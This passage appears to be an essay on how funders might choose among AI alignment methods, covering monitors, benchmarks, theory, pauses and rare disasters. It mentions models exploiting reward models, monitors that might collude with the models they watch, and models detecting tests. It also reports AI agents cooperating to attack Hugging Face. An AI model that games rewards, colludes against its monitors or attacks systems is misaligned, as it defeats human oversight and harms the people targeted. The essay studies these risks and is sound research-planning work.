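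Before paying for high-compute alignment, a funder can test monitors of different sizes on each kind of misbehaviour. McAleer also proposes building models that misbehave in known ways, so that researchers can study why heavy reinforcement learning causes misbehaviour. A better grader might be enough if models misbehave because they can exploit the reward model, but it might not be if long, goal-directed tasks cause the problem.

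### Problems that greater capability won't fix

adamk and colleagues, who include Ren, recommend choosing the problem first. They want safety researchers to work on problems that will persist as models become more capable, and to leave the rest to people who are improving capability anyway. They worry that if AI starts to automate AI research, developers may set aside little compute for safety, and researchers could waste it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

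Suppose two problems each affect 10% of a model's outputs, and greater capability will reduce the first to 2% in the next generation but leave the second at 10%. Halving what remains of each would then remove 1 percentage point of the first problem and 5 of the second. A method for the second problem may therefore be the better investment, even if it is labour-bounded.

It is hard to predict which problems will persist. adamk and colleagues distrust intuitive arguments about this and prefer to measure how closely each safety score correlates with capability. But these correlations can change, and the group expects that the one for sycophancy may. Someone who chose to work on sycophancy because it was getting worse might find that the problem goes away in later models.

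Their rule is also less useful for rejecting methods. Pachocki says that concrete progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. RLHF was key to building the first AI assistants, and advances in reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. A funder who avoided everything that also made models more capable would have missed both. adamk and colleagues would not recommend avoiding all such work, since their ideal is a training technique that makes safety improve along with capability.

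### Barak's graphs

Models can become better aligned as they become more capable and still not be aligned enough for the work people give them. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, illustrates this in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), whose graphs show his intuitions and use no data. In one of them, the level of alignment needed rises faster than the level achieved because people trust more capable models with more important work.

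The graph has no real numbers, so the size of the gap is a guess, but the reasoning is sound. If more work and higher stakes together raise the potential harm twentyfold, a fivefold fall in the error rate would look like excellent progress on a benchmark, but the expected harm would still quadruple. Funders who apply the rule of adamk and colleagues should therefore ask whether a problem will shrink enough, not just whether it will shrink.

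Barak wants to close the gap by finding productive ways to turn compute into better honesty, monitoring and understanding of users' intent. He also wants methods that can align very large groups of agents. He expects this to take many rounds of experiments and doesn't think alignment is missing just one clever idea.

Another of his graphs shows little scheming or collusion as models become more capable. Barak calls this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety, because it lets developers use models to monitor other models where human supervision is no longer reliable. He published the graph in March 2026, less than four months before hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. That attack weakens his claim about collusion, although it would be worse if a monitor colluded with the model it was meant to watch. Most compute-scaling oversight depends on AI judges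 or monitors, so widespread collusion of that kind could make several methods fail at once. Barak accepts that if models started scheming, researchers would struggle even to measure their alignment.

### The case for methods that don't scale

Compute-scaling methods need a reliable target, and labour-bounded work often supplies it. McAleer's adversarial training needs examples that people know to be cheating, and Anthropic's agents could fix alignment failures only once they had good benchmarks. If experts spend 500 hours building a benchmark and agents use it for 150 attempts, that is 3.3 hours of expert time per attempt. With 150,000 attempts, it is 12 seconds. The experts' work therefore becomes more valuable as compute gets cheaper, even though they work no faster.

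Labour-bounded methods can also protect people who use today's models. Barak says society can't wait for AI to solve alignment, because companies will meanwhile keep using AI for increasingly high-stakes work, including research on making AI more capable. A team that spends six months finding a dangerous fault in the model that writes a bank's payment software may prevent serious losses, even if its technique doesn't work on the next model.

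Such methods might be enough to let people hand research over to AI. If people only have to align one AI researcher about as capable as themselves, as Leike hopes, their methods don't have to work on anything stronger. Tracing circuits by hand would then be more practical, because hundreds of experts could spend a year on one model.

Barak rejects the claim that current alignment is good enough for this handover, and he had already argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that AI safety would not be solved on its own. The plan also saves labour only if the handover happens once, because people who have to examine every successor will need more hours with each generation. The need for ground truth is a stronger reason to fund labour-bounded work, because it applies whether or not the handover succeeds.

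### Resolution's portfolio and the case for theory

Irving's organisation, Resolution, plans to study learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, models' personas, the foundations of agency, and philosophy, because he doesn't think anyone knows which approach will work. He hopes that a few of these will produce useful results, and that success in one area can make up for gaps in another.

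If six research bets each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%. That chance is lower if they all rely on one assumption, such as that simple mathematics can describe the important risks. If the assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each bet has an independent 20% chance of success when it is, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 37%. A portfolio therefore needs bets that could fail for different reasons.

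Resolution differs from AI companies mainly in its focus on theory, which Irving says the companies hardly do. Companies learn mostly from experiments on their latest models, and he doubts that the results will still hold once models surpass people. He recalls that Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot, had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions but readily wrote racist poems when the team trained it to write poetry. Irving accepts that better models may generalize better, but he thinks companies rely on this too much.

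Resolution plans to complement the companies' work with small experiments that reproduce problems expected in superhuman models, and with mathematical models of those systems. Software can check a formal proof, so Irving expects AI to speed up theory more easily than experimental work. Theory could therefore become a compute-scaling method. People would still have to choose useful definitions, and a theorem about a simplified model might not cover what goes wrong in a real one. Irving says nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work for a superintelligent model.

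A proof that an oversight protocol fails even with unlimited compute would save funders from paying to scale it. Irving wants Resolution to celebrate such negative results as much as successes, and to use them as evidence when a slowdown is needed.

Irving gave three reasons not to put everything into one bet if time became very short. Extra spending on one area brings diminishing returns, even a week before superintelligence arrives people may still disagree about how much time is left, and staff need to know that they won't suddenly lose their jobs. Diminishing returns are also a reason not to fund only compute-scaling methods. Companies that own large amounts of compute already have an incentive to develop these methods, so outside money may achieve more elsewhere.

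### Slowing capability to match confidence

So far we have taken the pace of capability growth as given, but Pachocki wants confidence in safety to limit it. He expects confidence in monitoring to become an increasing bottleneck for AI progress. He proposes turning companies' own safety commitments into widely mandated standards for further development, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. In September 2026 he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

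Slower AI development would make more methods worth funding. The bank's automated review, for example, can keep up with new coding models only if the bank has time to add compute between releases. A team that needs a year to examine a model can help only if the developer doesn't replace the model after six months.

Developers could also use safer but less efficient methods. Irving thinks that during a temporary pause they might accept a training algorithm that is 2 to 10 times slower, but that this would be hard in a race between companies.

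Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, since people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure from other AI. He also says this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Barak worries that society is not preparing for AI and calls this perhaps the best argument for a pause. But he thinks a pause is impractical and isn't confident that governments would use the time well. OpenAI still directs its research towards self-improving AI because Pachocki believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Anyone who funds a method that works only if AI develops more slowly is therefore also betting that companies or governments will slow that development.

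### Average error and rare disasters

The best choice also depends on which failures a funder most wants to prevent. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs contain a small mistake that costs \$10, and one in ten million causes a loss of \$100 million. Averaged over all outputs, the small mistakes cost 20 cents per output and the disasters cost \$10. Preventing a tenth of the disasters would save \$1 per output, five times as much as eliminating every small mistake.

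Disasters this rare are very hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten million, a developer would need about 30 million independent tests without a failure. A developer with enough compute could run that many short tests, but they would give little reassurance if the model could detect that it was being tested or if the danger appeared only after months of work. Someone mainly worried about disasters therefore has more reason to fund searches for the worst cases, research into why models fail, and limits on what models can do.

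| Time before models surpass their overseers | Main concern is average error | Main concern is rare disasters |
|---|---|---|
| One or two years | More human labels and better-targeted review | Expert inspection of the strongest models, tight limits on their access, and slower releases |
| Ten years or more | AI judges and debate that improve with compute, with regular human checks | Theory, automated interpretability and adversarial search |

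A funder who doesn't know how much time is left could start by funding tests with known answers. Human reviewers, AI judges and interpretability tools all need such tests to show whether they can find a deliberately planted fault.
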